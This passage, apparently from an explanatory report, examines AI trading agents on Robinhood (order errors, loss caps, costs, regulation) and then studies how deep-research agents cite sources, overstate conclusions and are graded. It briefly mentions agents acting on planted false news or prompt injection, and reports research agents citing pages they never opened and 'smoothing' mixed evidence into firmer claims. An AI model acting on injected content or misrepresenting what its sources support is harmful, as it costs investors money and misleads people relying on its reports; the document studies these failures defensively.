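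Agents can also lose points because a question has more than one reasonable answer. American health insurers must pay rebates if they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. Vals AI asked whether the insurer Centene had to pay them in 2020 or 2025. The expected answer was no for both years. The agent calculated the right shares, 86.2% and 91.9%, and correctly found that Centene came closer to owing rebates in 2020. But it answered that some of Centene's local plans owed rebates even though the company as a whole did not, and cited a news report about rebates in Missouri. The graders gave it 60%.

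That answer may well be better than the expected one, because the agent explained that insurers calculate rebates separately for each state and plan. An analyst could use it, but would first have to decide whether the bank needs the company-wide ratio or the amount Centene paid.

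## Portfolio assistants and agents that trade for private investors

Since spring 2026, several American brokers have let private investors connect or build agents that trade with real money. A bank can have a second employee check an agent's work before it takes effect, but a private investor usually has nobody to do this and may be using an agent because they lack the time or knowledge to do the analysis themselves.

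A portfolio assistant is an agent that analyses an investor's holdings and may also propose or place trades. How much harm it can do depends mainly on which of these actions it is allowed to take.

| Level | Typical request | What the agent can change | What the investor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | "What risks am I exposed to?" | Nothing | Decides whether to trade |
| Propose | "How do I get back to 60% shares?" | Nothing until the investor agrees | Approves or rejects each order |
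| Trade | "Buy $100 of this stock whenever it falls 2% in a day" | The holdings | Sets limits and watches the account |

OpenAI's ChatGPT was at the first level in May 2026, when it could analyse a user's financial data but couldn't trade, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. A wrong explanation can still be expensive, for example if an assistant calls a portfolio of five funds well diversified when all five hold the same ten companies. But the investor loses money only by acting on the mistake, and has time to ask someone else first. At the second level the investor is in the loop, and at the third they are at best on the loop.

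### From a sentence to an order

Suppose an investor keeps $5,000 in an account that an agent can trade. The account holds $2,500 in a technology fund, $2,000 in a fund that covers the whole US stock market, and $500 in cash. The investor writes to the agent, "Bring my tech holdings down to 30%."

The agent starts by reading the holdings and current prices. The broker Robinhood provides a separate tool for each step. Its *Trading with your agent* lists tools that read accounts, positions and prices, and others that simulate, place or cancel an order.

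Next, the agent has to work out what the investor means. If only the technology fund counts as tech, it makes up 50% of the account, and the agent should sell $1,000 of it. But the broad fund also owns technology companies. If they make up 35% of that fund, the investor has another $700 in tech, and the agent has to sell $1,700. "My" could also mean more than this one account. If the investor has a second account with $45,000, of which $13,000 is in the technology fund, that fund makes up 31% of the two accounts combined, and selling $500 is enough.

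All three answers are reasonable, so the agent should ask. If it guesses wrong, the broker's software won't catch the mistake, because the software can check whether the investor owns the shares but not what the investor wanted.

Once the agent knows the amount, it chooses the type of order. A market order trades at the best available price, and a limit order trades only at a stated price or better. The agent then checks the order against the investor's limits and can simulate it to see any warnings from the broker. If the investor requires approval, the agent waits for it before submitting the order. The broker executes the order and notifies the investor. The agent should then look up the result, because an order may go through only in part or not at all.

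FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood* describes software that runs trading agents and, by default, does everything except send the orders, so an investor can rehearse the process without risking money.

### Repeated orders, old prices and fast markets

Some instructions that seem precise don't specify how often an agent should act. One sample instruction in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* tells the agent to buy $100 of an invented stock every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Suppose the stock is down 2% at 1 p.m. and stays there until the market closes at 4 p.m. An agent that checks every minute will find the condition met about 180 times. If it buys each time, it will spend $18,000, or the whole account balance if that is less. The investor probably meant one purchase a day, so the agent needs an explicit daily maximum and a reliable record of what it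 has already bought.

A lost connection can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If an agent submits an order and receives no reply, it may submit the order again even though the first one went through. It should check the status of the first order before sending a second.

An agent that relies on an old price can fail to trade when it should. Robinhood's price tool returns both the current price and the previous day's closing price. Suppose a share closes at $50 and opens the next morning at $40 after bad news. An agent told to sell below $45 won't sell if it reads the closing price by mistake. A price can also go out of date while the agent waits for approval.

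In a fast market, a correct price is soon out of date. An agent that decides to sell at $45 may get only $41 with a market order. A limit order at $45 would prevent that, but if the price keeps falling, the investor still owns the shares. The investor should therefore decide in advance whether selling the shares matters more than the price.

An agent can also act on information that someone planted. Robinhood suggests having agents look at news and social media before they assess a stock. A fraudster who owns a stock could post false good news about it and sell once the agents have bought.

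### Robinhood opens its platform to agents

On 27 May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents (Robinhood, 2026). Customers link an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. At first the agents could trade only shares, but Finder, a financial comparison site, reports that they can now also trade options and cryptocurrency.

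The most important safeguard is a separate account. An agent can trade only with the money the customer puts there, so it can't sell the shares in their main account. It can still read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including balances and past orders. This lets it analyse the whole portfolio, but the data also goes to the company that provides the agent, whose terms then apply.

Robinhood notifies the customer after every trade and shows the agent's activity in the app, where the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap. This helps the customer stop a long series of bad trades, but it doesn't prevent the first one. In a dispute, Robinhood's support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did.

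Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information. Most were experimenting, and some seemed to use their agents mainly for research. By the time Robinhood published its second-quarter results, nearly 100,000 customers had agent accounts, which held over $100 million in total, or roughly $1,000 each.

### The September release

On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) announced Robinhood Agents, which customers can set up inside its app without connecting outside software. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, Roberts (2026) described a demonstration in which a user names an agent, chooses an OpenAI or Anthropic model and gives it instructions in plain English, such as to buy $200 of Ford stock. Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that week, but Robinhood said only that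 the agents would be available "soon" to eligible US customers. The 29 million figure is therefore the total number of customers, not the number using agents.

The new agents also trade from a separate account, and customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time. Robinhood asks customers to approve each trade unless they turn this setting off. That default is an improvement because many people never change their settings. Not all customers who connect their own agents have this setting yet. Those without it can tell an agent to show them each order before placing it, but this only works if the agent follows the instruction.

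Robinhood also lists a feature called Loops as coming soon on its product page, *Put institutional power to work*. Loops will let an agent repeat a task on a schedule or run continuously. A customer could have the agent check the market every morning and trade if certain conditions are met, or look for opportunities overnight.

If an agent runs in a loop but needs approval for each trade, a trade it finds at 3 a.m. has to wait until the customer wakes up, and the opportunity may be gone by then. Customers who want overnight trading will therefore be tempted to turn approval off, but repeated mistakes are hardest to notice without it.

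Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing the agent before its release, allowed automated tasks to run as often as every minute. Pausing the agent stopped new orders but did not cancel those already submitted. If the customer version works the same way, customers who pause the agent will also have to check for open orders.

Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* compares the different controls that other companies have chosen. Public, another broker, requires the customer to approve an agent before it goes live. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets customers set strict limits on trade size and spending, and likens its agent tool to a gift card. SoFi's Composer follows rules that the customer sets and can first test on past data. Fixed rules make the system less flexible, but the customer can see in advance what it will do.

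### What a small account pays

Robinhood charges no commission on shares, but trading still costs money. Buyers usually pay slightly more for a share than sellers receive, a gap called the spread. If buying shares and selling them again costs 0.1% of the amount traded, an agent that does this with its whole account every trading day spends about 25% of the account's value on trading costs in a year.

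Robinhood earns money when trading firms pay it for customers' orders, so it benefits if agents trade more. That doesn't mean the company makes them trade too much, but frequent trading isn't a sign that an agent is doing a good job.

Data subscriptions can cost even more relative to a small account. Robinhood offers extra data from other companies for its new agents, mostly for $5 to $10 a month, with one options service at $30. On a $1,000 account, $10 a month comes to 12% a year, so the agent would have to beat a simple index fund by 12 percentage points to pay for one subscription. Robinhood also charges for using the AI models, although one of the cheaper ones is free until the end of 2026.

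### What 30 million transactions a day means

Roberts wrote that agents were transacting on Robinhood's platform nearly 30 million times a day, and that over 150,000 customers had opened agent accounts. Robinhood, however, says that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. That figure counts tool calls, so a price lookup counts the same as a trade.

30,000,000 ÷ 150,000 = 200 tool calls per account per day

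The amount of money involved also shows that most of these calls can't be trades. Finder gives later figures of about 200,000 customers and just over $1.6 billion traded in total. Spread over the four months from the launch to the September announcement, that would be about $13 million a day, or an average of 43 cents per trade if there were 30 million trades a day.

A customer who had to approve all 200 tool calls, at ten seconds each, would spend more than half an hour a day on it, almost all of it on harmless lookups. Approving only the trades would take far less time. The $1.6 billion comes to about $8,000 per customer. At $200 a trade, that is 40 trades in at least four months, or at most one every three days.

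The typical customer could easily approve each of those trades. But activity varies widely between accounts, and a few very active ones may place most of the trades. A customer whose agent trades a hundred times a day will probably approve orders without reading them or turn the approval setting off, so they need limits that work without their attention.

### Why a cap on each trade doesn't cap the loss

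Suppose an investor puts $2,000 into an agent's account and sets a limit of $500 per trade. This caps the size of each trade but not the total loss, because the agent can trade more than once. Say it buys $500 of a stock, sells after the price has fallen 4%, and loses $20. If it does the same thing 30 times in a day, it loses $600 without breaking the limit.

The agent can also put everything into one company by placing four $500 orders for the same stock. If the company then collapses, the investor loses the full $2,000. For an agent that buys shares without borrowing, the most it can lose in a day is:

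maximum loss = the smaller of (number of purchases × $500) and the account's balance

After four purchases, the limit per trade no longer protects the investor, but the balance of the separate account still does, as long as nobody adds money during the day. The separate account is therefore the stronger safeguard, and an investor should put in only what they can afford to lose. An automatic monthly deposit weakens this safeguard because it keeps giving new money to a losing agent.

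A limit on the day's total loss would help more than a smaller limit per trade. The broker's software could block new purchases once the account is down $200 for the day. But shares already in the account could keep falling, and if the software tries to sell them, the loss may exceed the limit before the order goes through.

Options and borrowing change the risks for an investor. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price until a set date. The seller receives a fee and must complete the trade if the buyer uses that right.

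| What the agent does | What goes wrong | Loss on a $2,000 account |
|---|---|---|
| Buys shares with $2,000 in cash | The company collapses | $2,000 |
| Buys options with $2,000 in cash | They expire worthless | $2,000, possibly within days |
| Borrows $2,000 and buys $4,000 of shares | The shares fall by 60% | $2,400, plus interest |
| For $200, sells someone the right to buy 100 shares at $50, without owning any | The price rises to $80 | $2,800 |

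An agent that only buys options can't lose more than it pays for them, but options can become worthless much faster than shares usually do. Selling options or borrowing can leave the investor owing money. Brokers restrict both and normally sell some of the shares before losses exceed the account balance, but a sudden overnight fall in prices may leave no time for that. Finder reports that Robinhood's agents can't place orders that combine several options. An investor who wants to lose no more than the account balance should also give the agent an account without borrowing and forbid it to sell options.

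### Can language models beat the market?

Live tests have produced large gains and losses, but these are weak evidence of skill. In Alpha Arena, a contest that the startup Nof1 held over about two and a half weeks in October and November 2025, six language models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% after fees, and a DeepSeek model gained about 5%. The other four lost roughly 30% to 63%, with OpenAI's GPT-5 in last place. Bitcoin's price hardly changed during the contest. The models could trade with borrowed money, which made both gains and losses larger. Their developers have since replaced all six with stronger models.

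If six people traded at random, each with an even chance of beating the market, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of them beat it and looked skilled. Luck could also explain why one of the eight agents that JPMorgan tested on past data did best. The same problem affects Robinhood customers who, according to The Information, set agents against each other or compare an agent's results with their own, since one has to come first whether or not it is skilled.

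A longer test helps, but only slowly, because luck evens out in proportion to the square root of time. The number of years needed to tell skill from luck with reasonable confidence is roughly:

years = (2 × typical yearly gap between portfolio and index ÷ true yearly advantage)²

If luck in an agent's choices typically puts its annual return 20 percentage points above or below the index, and its skill adds 5 points a year, an investor would need (2 × 20 ÷ 5)², or 64, years of results to distinguish the skill from luck. Even an advantage of 20 points a year would take four years to confirm, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

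A short test is much better at revealing an agent's faults than at showing whether it can keep making money. Within a week, an investor can see whether the agent exceeds its limits, misreads instructions or loses money by trading too often. This makes it sensible to start with a small account, though a profitable first month is not a good reason to add more money.

### When many agents make the same trade

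If thousands of agents buy or sell the same thing at once, they can move prices and lose money together, whereas a single private investor's mistake normally affects only that investor. Suchitra Nair of the consultancy Deloitte warns in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that agents could react to the same signals and move deposits so quickly that they speed up a bank run.

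One reason to expect this is that customers had only three models to choose from in the demonstration that Roberts saw. Robinhood is also making one model free, which will attract many customers to it. If many of them also schedule a check for the same time each morning, their agents will be using the same news and prices.

But their instructions, holdings and data differ, and even identical instructions don't always lead to identical trades. The six models in Alpha Arena received the same market data and instructions, yet the best and worst results were more than 80 percentage points apart. This is only weak evidence against the risk, since thousands of copies of one model are likely to behave more alike than six different models.

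For now, agents on Robinhood trade too little to disturb the market as a whole. They trade an average of about $13 million a day, while hundreds of billions of dollars of shares change hands daily in the United States. Shares in small companies are more exposed. Another of Robinhood's sample instructions is to build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. If 20,000 agents followed it and each put $100 into the same company, their orders would total $2 million. In a stock that normally trades $1 million a day, that could push the price up sharply, and the last agents to buy would pay the most.

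### Is it financial advice?

Robinhood maintains that hosting agents is not financial advice. Roberts reports that the company compares an agent's suggestions to what customers might hear from a friend or find on the internet. The terms for its employee testers describe the agent as carrying out strategies that the user sets up and authorises, and leave the user to judge whether an investment is suitable. In its public warnings, Robinhood also holds customers responsible for every trade.

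On 23 June 2026, before Robinhood had released its own agents, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives questioned this approach in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American brokers and investment advisers. They asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July (Foster and Sherman, 2026). The main questions were whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. The lawmakers also asked whether agents must act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts of interest.

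The lawmakers also ask whether the SEC has required limits on order size, approval procedures or records of trades. They ask whether it has assessed the risk that agents act on outdated or invented information, rumours or prompt injection, or that many agents trade in similar ways, and whether its existing powers are sufficient. They urge the SEC to return to the concerns behind a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in software that brokers and advisers use with investors.

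Robinhood's argument is strongest for the service it launched in May, where the customer chose an agent from another company and Robinhood supplied the account and the tools. A broker doesn't become an adviser just because a customer asks ChatGPT about a stock and then places an order.

The argument is weaker for Robinhood Agents because Robinhood selects the models, connects them to the customer's portfolio and offers them extra data inside its own app. The terms for employee testers call the agent a "first-party experience", although they attribute its answers to the outside model. Unlike a friend offering a tip, the agent has access to the customer's holdings and the power to trade, and it is provided by a broker that earns money when the customer trades more.

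The customer's request should matter too. An agent that buys $200 of Ford stock on request carries out an order. If the customer asks it to build a portfolio, it has to choose the investments, which is much closer to what an adviser does. Robinhood already has a registered investment adviser that manages portfolios for a fee, so a customer could get a portfolio from either the agent or the adviser, with different legal protection.

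If every answer counted as advice, a broker might remove useful explanations or offer agents only to wealthy customers. It would be reasonable to exempt general information and specific orders from the rules on advice, but apply those rules when an agent that the broker provides chooses investments for a particular customer. The broker would then have to make sure the investments suited that customer, and a warning that the agent can make mistakes wouldn't be enough.

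Reuters reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority will apply its existing rules to the AI agents banks offer consumers. Those rules hold senior managers responsible for wrongdoing and require firms to put customers' interests first. In the United States, FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, has recommended that brokers track what agents do and decide where the agents need human oversight.

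## How a research agent produces a report, and where errors enter

Companies often sell research agents, such as the one that wrote the heat pump report, under the name "deep research". The citations in their reports should make them easy to check, but many citations lead to pages that don't support the sentences they're attached to.

### From question to report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the design behind Claude's Research feature. A lead agent studies the question, makes a plan and saves it, because the model can hold only a limited amount of text and could lose the plan during a long job. It then creates several subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each one part of the question. The subagents search in parallel, judge what they find, search again and send their findings back. The lead agent decides whether more research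 is needed and, once it has enough, writes the report. A separate citation agent then compares the report with the documents to work out where the citations belong.

Other products differ in the details, but most go through similar stages. For the heat pump report, they might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify | Finds out whether "Europe" includes Britain | It guesses, and researches the wrong market |
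| Plan | Splits the question into sales, prices and competitors | Omission: it forgets subsidies |
| Search | Sends a subagent after each part | Two subagents do the same work and nobody covers prices |
| Select | Chooses which results to use | Poor sources, or sources from one side only |
| Read | Looks for the figures | Misreading: it takes units shipped for units installed |
| Take notes | Condenses each source | Lost qualification: "in Germany" disappears |
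| Write | Combines the notes | It draws a conclusion that no source supports |
| Cite | Links sentences to pages | The page doesn't contain the figure |

An agent can avoid the first error by asking the user, but it can also ask too much. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on everyday and professional research tasks that they had to finish on their own. Some runs failed because the agent stopped to ask a question. In others, the agent used evidence from outside the period the task specified.

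Dividing a search among subagents makes it faster but can leave gaps and duplicate work. When Anthropic's early lead agent simply told its subagents to research the semiconductor shortage, one researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent an objective, clear boundaries and advice on sources. It also added rules for how much effort to spend on a question, because early versions sometimes created 50 subagents for a simple question.

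Human testers noticed a problem that Anthropic's automated tests had missed. The agents preferred content farms (websites that produce cheap articles designed to rank high in search results) to academic papers further down the list. Instructions about source quality helped. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related error, in which an agent relies on a source it found early and ignores later ones that contradict it.

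### Pages that the agent never opened

An agent may cite a page after seeing only the few lines that the search engine showed. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) checked the logs behind 65 reports from each of two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 19% of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from extracts of about 585 characters, the length of a short paragraph. An agent that sees only the first lines of a study might read that heat pumps cut heating bills but miss the explanation further down that this applied only to well-insulated houses.

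Singha Roy and colleagues call the result "smoothing", meaning that a report states a firmer conclusion than its mixed or limited evidence justifies. For example, three studies might find that heat pumps lower bills in new houses, while a fourth finds that they raise bills in old ones. A report that cites all four and concludes that heat pumps save money has smoothed the evidence, even though three of the citations support that conclusion.

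To measure this, they had one AI agent collect passages that support each of a report's main conclusions, and another look for passages that limit or contradict it. A language model then rated the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). The researchers consider a score of 3 or more materially misleading. On the largest of four question sets, 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These shares are rough, because a human rater gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the model had flagged. The differences between the systems are more convincing than the exact shares because they are so large.

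The researchers then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the pages they had cited, and told them to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of materially misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less. An agent that has read only an extract can respond to the instruction by adding vague hedges, but it can't state a condition that the extract left out.

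### Errors between the notes and the report

Information passes through several agents before it reaches a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces the errors in three leading open-source systems to where they arose. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 4% of the extracts from single documents were faulty, but 71% of the sampled sentences in notes combining several documents contained a mistake, such as an unsupported statement or a missing citation.

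In AI-Q's finished reports, the cited sources supported 59% of the sentences that needed a citation. The other two systems managed 29% and 7%. About 85% of AI-Q's errors arose with the lead agent, and most of these were citation errors, not inventions. The lead agent had found the information in its notes but cited no source for it, cited too few, or relied on a note that had no source itself. (The method starts from the finished report and works backwards until it reaches an agent that made a mistake. If a subagent and the lead agent both got something wrong, it blames the lead agent, so the 85% may be too high.)

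Hirsch and colleagues tested two simple fixes on 50 questions. One gave the lead agent the original extracts instead of the subagents' notes, and the other told it not to use information that lacked a citation. Each raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%, though with so few questions, the gain could partly be luck. Neither fix reduced the overall quality of the reports.

### Four properties of a citation

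Suppose the heat pump report states that sales in Europe rose by 12% last year and links to a page. The citation can go wrong in four ways.

| Property | How it fails | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The link works | The page no longer exists | Software that opens the link |
| The page is on the subject | The page is about air conditioners | A glance |
| The page supports the claim | The page gives 12% for Germany only | Comparing the sentence with the passage |
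| The claim is true | The page itself has the wrong figure | Independent evidence, such as official statistics |

A citation can have the first two properties and still be useless. The last two are independent, since a sentence can be true when the page it links to doesn't mention it, or false when it links to a manufacturer's press release that supports it word for word. An agent that copies its sources faithfully will therefore also copy their mistakes.

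In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC measured the first three properties. They gave 14 language models the same search tools and 130 research questions. Ordinary software split each report into sentences, matched the sentences with their citations and fetched every cited page. A language model then judged whether each page was on the subject and whether it supported the sentence.

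For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The table shows seven of these models, released in 2025 and early 2026.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
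| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-5.2. Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, beat all but one of the other models. The three open models in the test often failed to produce a cited report.

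Onweller and colleagues' label for the last column, "factual accuracy", is misleading because the column measures whether the cited page supports each claim. A claim fails if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. GPT-5 Mini's 39% means that a reader who followed the links wouldn't have found support for the other 61% of its claims, though some of those may be true. The method is also strict with agents that cite once per paragraph, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A sentence of general background can therefore count as a failure even if the citation was meant only for a later sentence.

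### Why more searching can make citations worse

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls per report. With more tool calls, the links still worked and the cited pages stayed relevant, but the pages supported a smaller share of the claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
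| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper gives the average fall as about 42%, which is in percentage points:

(61.9 + 22.1) ÷ 2 = 42 points

GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its starting score and Opus 4.6 lost 28%, an average of about 53%. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 tool calls, while Opus 4.6 declined slowly and hardly changed after 50 calls.

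Onweller and colleagues suspect that information overload causes errors. A model that has collected hundreds of passages has more chances to attach a figure to the wrong page or merge two findings into a sentence that neither source supports. The system may also have to shorten its earlier notes to make room for new ones, and Hirsch and colleagues found many errors at this step.

But the reports probably changed too. An agent that has run two searches can make only a few simple claims, which are easy to support, while one that has run 150 can compare countries and explain trends, which often takes several sources per sentence. Singha Roy and colleagues' results also count against a simple overload effect. Systems that cited more documents tended to overstate their conclusions more, but within any one system the number of documents made almost no difference. To separate the two explanations,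 researchers could vary the number of searches while asking for the same number of claims on the same points.

More searching also has benefits that this experiment doesn't measure. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that the amount of text an agent processed explained 80% of the differences in performance. BrowseComp checks one short answer, so an agent can search widely and discard almost everything, whereas an agent writing a report has to keep much of what it found and attribute it correctly.

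A report with a lower share of supported claims can still be more useful. Suppose a short report makes 10 claims and supports 8, while a long one makes 60 and supports 35. The long report has over four times as many supported claims, but it also has 25 unsupported ones instead of 2, and the reader doesn't know which they are. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2026), a test whose questions many of these studies reuse, therefore measures both the number of effective citations and their accuracy.

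### What a report leaves out

Checking citations can't reveal missing evidence. A report on whether a city should ban gas boilers could cite ten sound studies of the health benefits and no studies of the costs, and every citation would pass the check.

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested AI search engines and deep research products for this problem, including versions of GPT-5, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini from around 2025. The products often gave one-sided answers to debated questions. Their deep research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search but still highly one-sided. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%, similar to the range Onweller and colleagues found, although the two studies used different systems and methods.

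The wording of a user's question can make a report one-sided. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that agents overstated their conclusions more when a user asked which of two approaches was more promising. The user has asked for a choice, and the agent leaves out qualifications that would make that choice less clear.

In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 research requests, each with 20 to 43 criteria for grading the resulting report. For example, a report on whether social media has done more good than harm should cover at least five areas of society, and it loses points for sweeping statements about mental health without citations. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's, Google's and Perplexity's deep research products all met less than 68% of the criteria on average. They mainly failed by missing things the request implied but didn't state, and by reasoning poorly about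 what they had found.

The missing 32% mostly reflects incomplete work and weak reasoning, not false statements. Experts in designing such tasks wrote the criteria. They had backgrounds in science or engineering and were not necessarily specialists in each subject, so a historian or a tax lawyer might have chosen different criteria.

### Whether newer agents do better

The best agents of autumn 2026 probably support their claims better than those of a year earlier, but the evidence is indirect because each new study uses its own questions and scale. The most recent product comparison, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), covers nine systems and 40 tasks. The table shows five of the systems.

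| Product | Model | Evidence score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-6 | 86 | 83 |
| LongCat-DeepResearch | LongCat | 84 | 83 |
| Claude Research | Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 67 |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen Deep Research | Qwen 3.8 Max | 40 | 38 |

The evidence score combines ratings of each report's sources with comparisons between reports. A score of 86 therefore doesn't mean that sources supported 86% of the claims, and it can't be compared with Onweller and colleagues' 77%. Several of the researchers work for Meituan, the company behind LongCat. Still, the 40-point gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is hard to explain by the method alone, and Singha Roy and colleagues also found Google's product much weaker than OpenAI's models.

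Results on completeness are less encouraging. The best agent in Wang and colleagues' LifeSearch test, GPT-5.6 Sol, met 63% of the weighted criteria, no more than the leaders in ResearchRubrics. The LifeSearch experts made tasks harder when agents found them too easy, so this doesn't mean that agents have stopped improving. On DeepResearch Bench II, where older and newer products answer the same questions, the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gemini's product scored 40.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 41.4 with Gemini 3 Pro. Claude's product scored 48.2 in a separate run by the LongCat team. On *DRBench Pro* (2026), which measures how much of the relevant knowledge a report covers, OpenAI's older o3 Deep Research scored 49%.

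Newer models still misjudge what their sources establish. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) asked models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whether anyone had already studied a given research question. The models tend to treat new questions as already studied. A company that asked an agent whether its idea was new could drop a good project because of a paper on a related subject.

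### Language models as graders

In most of these studies, a language model did much of the grading. Checking thousands of citations by hand would take months, and a model can do it in hours. But the model's grading mistakes also affect the scores.

In LifeSearch, the best of 11 grading set-ups agreed with human experts on 84% of the criteria. Suppose a grader that is right 84% of the time checks an agent's citations, and is equally likely to err on good and bad ones. If pages really support 90% of the agent's claims, the grader will report:

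0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 = 77%

With random grading errors of this size, an agent whose claims were all supported would score only 84%, and one with 34% of its claims supported would score 39%. A true range of 34% to 90% would become the 39% to 77% that Onweller and colleagues measured. Their grader may be more accurate than that, since they adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand.

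But grading errors are often systematic. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index greatly overrated polished work with hidden flaws, and AI graders could overrate a fluent report with many links in the same way. Wu and colleagues' grader agreed with people on the winner, or on a tie, in 86% of overall comparisons but only 59% of comparisons of evidence. Letting it look up sources didn't improve its overall agreement with people, possibly because the people also preferred reports that read well, and a faulty source seldom changed their minds.

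The choice of grader also affects results. *DRACO* (2026), a test based on requests from Perplexity's users, ranked Perplexity's own product first. According to Steel.dev, a website that tracks results on this test, Anthropic found that changing the grader moved scores by 10 to 25 points but didn't change the ranking. When Wu and colleagues replaced their grader, GPT-5.5, with a DeepSeek model, the ranking of systems also stayed the same, but with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, it matched the original only weakly.

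A grader might also favour models from its own developer. GPT-5.5 was the grader in CompareDR, where ChatGPT came first. But in LifeSearch the grader was a Gemini model and an OpenAI model still came first, so favouritism is unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead. A buyer can reasonably act on a 40-point gap between two products, but a lead of two or three points doesn't justify paying more.

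## Checking a research report before relying on it

Even the best research agents sometimes cite pages that don't support their claims, so anyone who acts on a report needs a way to find the errors that matter. Checking every sentence with equal care can take as long as writing the report. It is usually better to start from the conclusion and work backwards through the claims it depends on.

### From the conclusion back to the sources

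Suppose the finished heat pump report makes 60 claims and recommends that a manufacturer lease a new factory. It says that Europeans bought 3 million heat pumps last year and that sales are growing by 12% a year. In three years, annual sales would reach:

3 million × 1.12³ = about 4.2 million

The manufacturer has 2% of the market, so it would sell about 84,000 units a year. The factory breaks even at 80,000.

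The reader first marks the claims on which the recommendation depends. One test is to change a claim to a plausible alternative and see whether the recommendation still holds. Suppose a report recommends building a heat pump factory that would lose money if sales grew by less than about 10% a year. The recommendation depends on the growth rate, but not on the year in which engineers built the first heat pump. The reader should also look for assumptions that the report never states, for example that governments will keep subsidising heat pumps.

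The reader then opens the source of each decisive claim, looks for the passage that supports it, and checks that the place, period and unit match the claim. Here, the cited page gives 12% for Germany only and 4% for Europe as a whole. If a page repeats a figure from elsewhere, the reader has to trace it to the original and count all websites that copy the same original, such as a press release, as one source.

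Next, the reader redoes the calculations with the figures from the sources. At 4% growth, annual sales reach only 3.4 million units, the manufacturer sells about 67,500 of them, and the factory loses money.

The reader also needs to search for evidence against the recommendation, such as planned subsidy cuts or a competitor's new factory. An agent can help if the reader starts a new conversation, leaves out the first report, and asks the agent to argue against the lease. But it may overlook the same things as the first agent, so a phone call to someone who installs heat pumps could be more useful than another search.

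Finally, the reader records who checked what. Part of the record might look like this:

| Claim | Check | Result | Who and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales are growing by 12% | Opened the cited page | Wrong: 12% is Germany, Europe is 4% | Priya, 3 March |
| The manufacturer will sell 84,000 units | Recalculated with 4% growth | Wrong: about 67,500 | Priya, 3 March |
| Subsidies will continue (unstated) | Searched for planned cuts | Uncertain: one country plans a cut | Tom, 4 March |
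| 54 background claims | None | Unknown | Nobody |

The last row is easy to leave out, but without it, a director who sees that two people reviewed the report may assume they checked all of it.

### What a random check misses

Suppose three of the 60 claims are false, and the reader checks ten claims at random. The check misses all three if they are among the 50 claims that the reader doesn't open:

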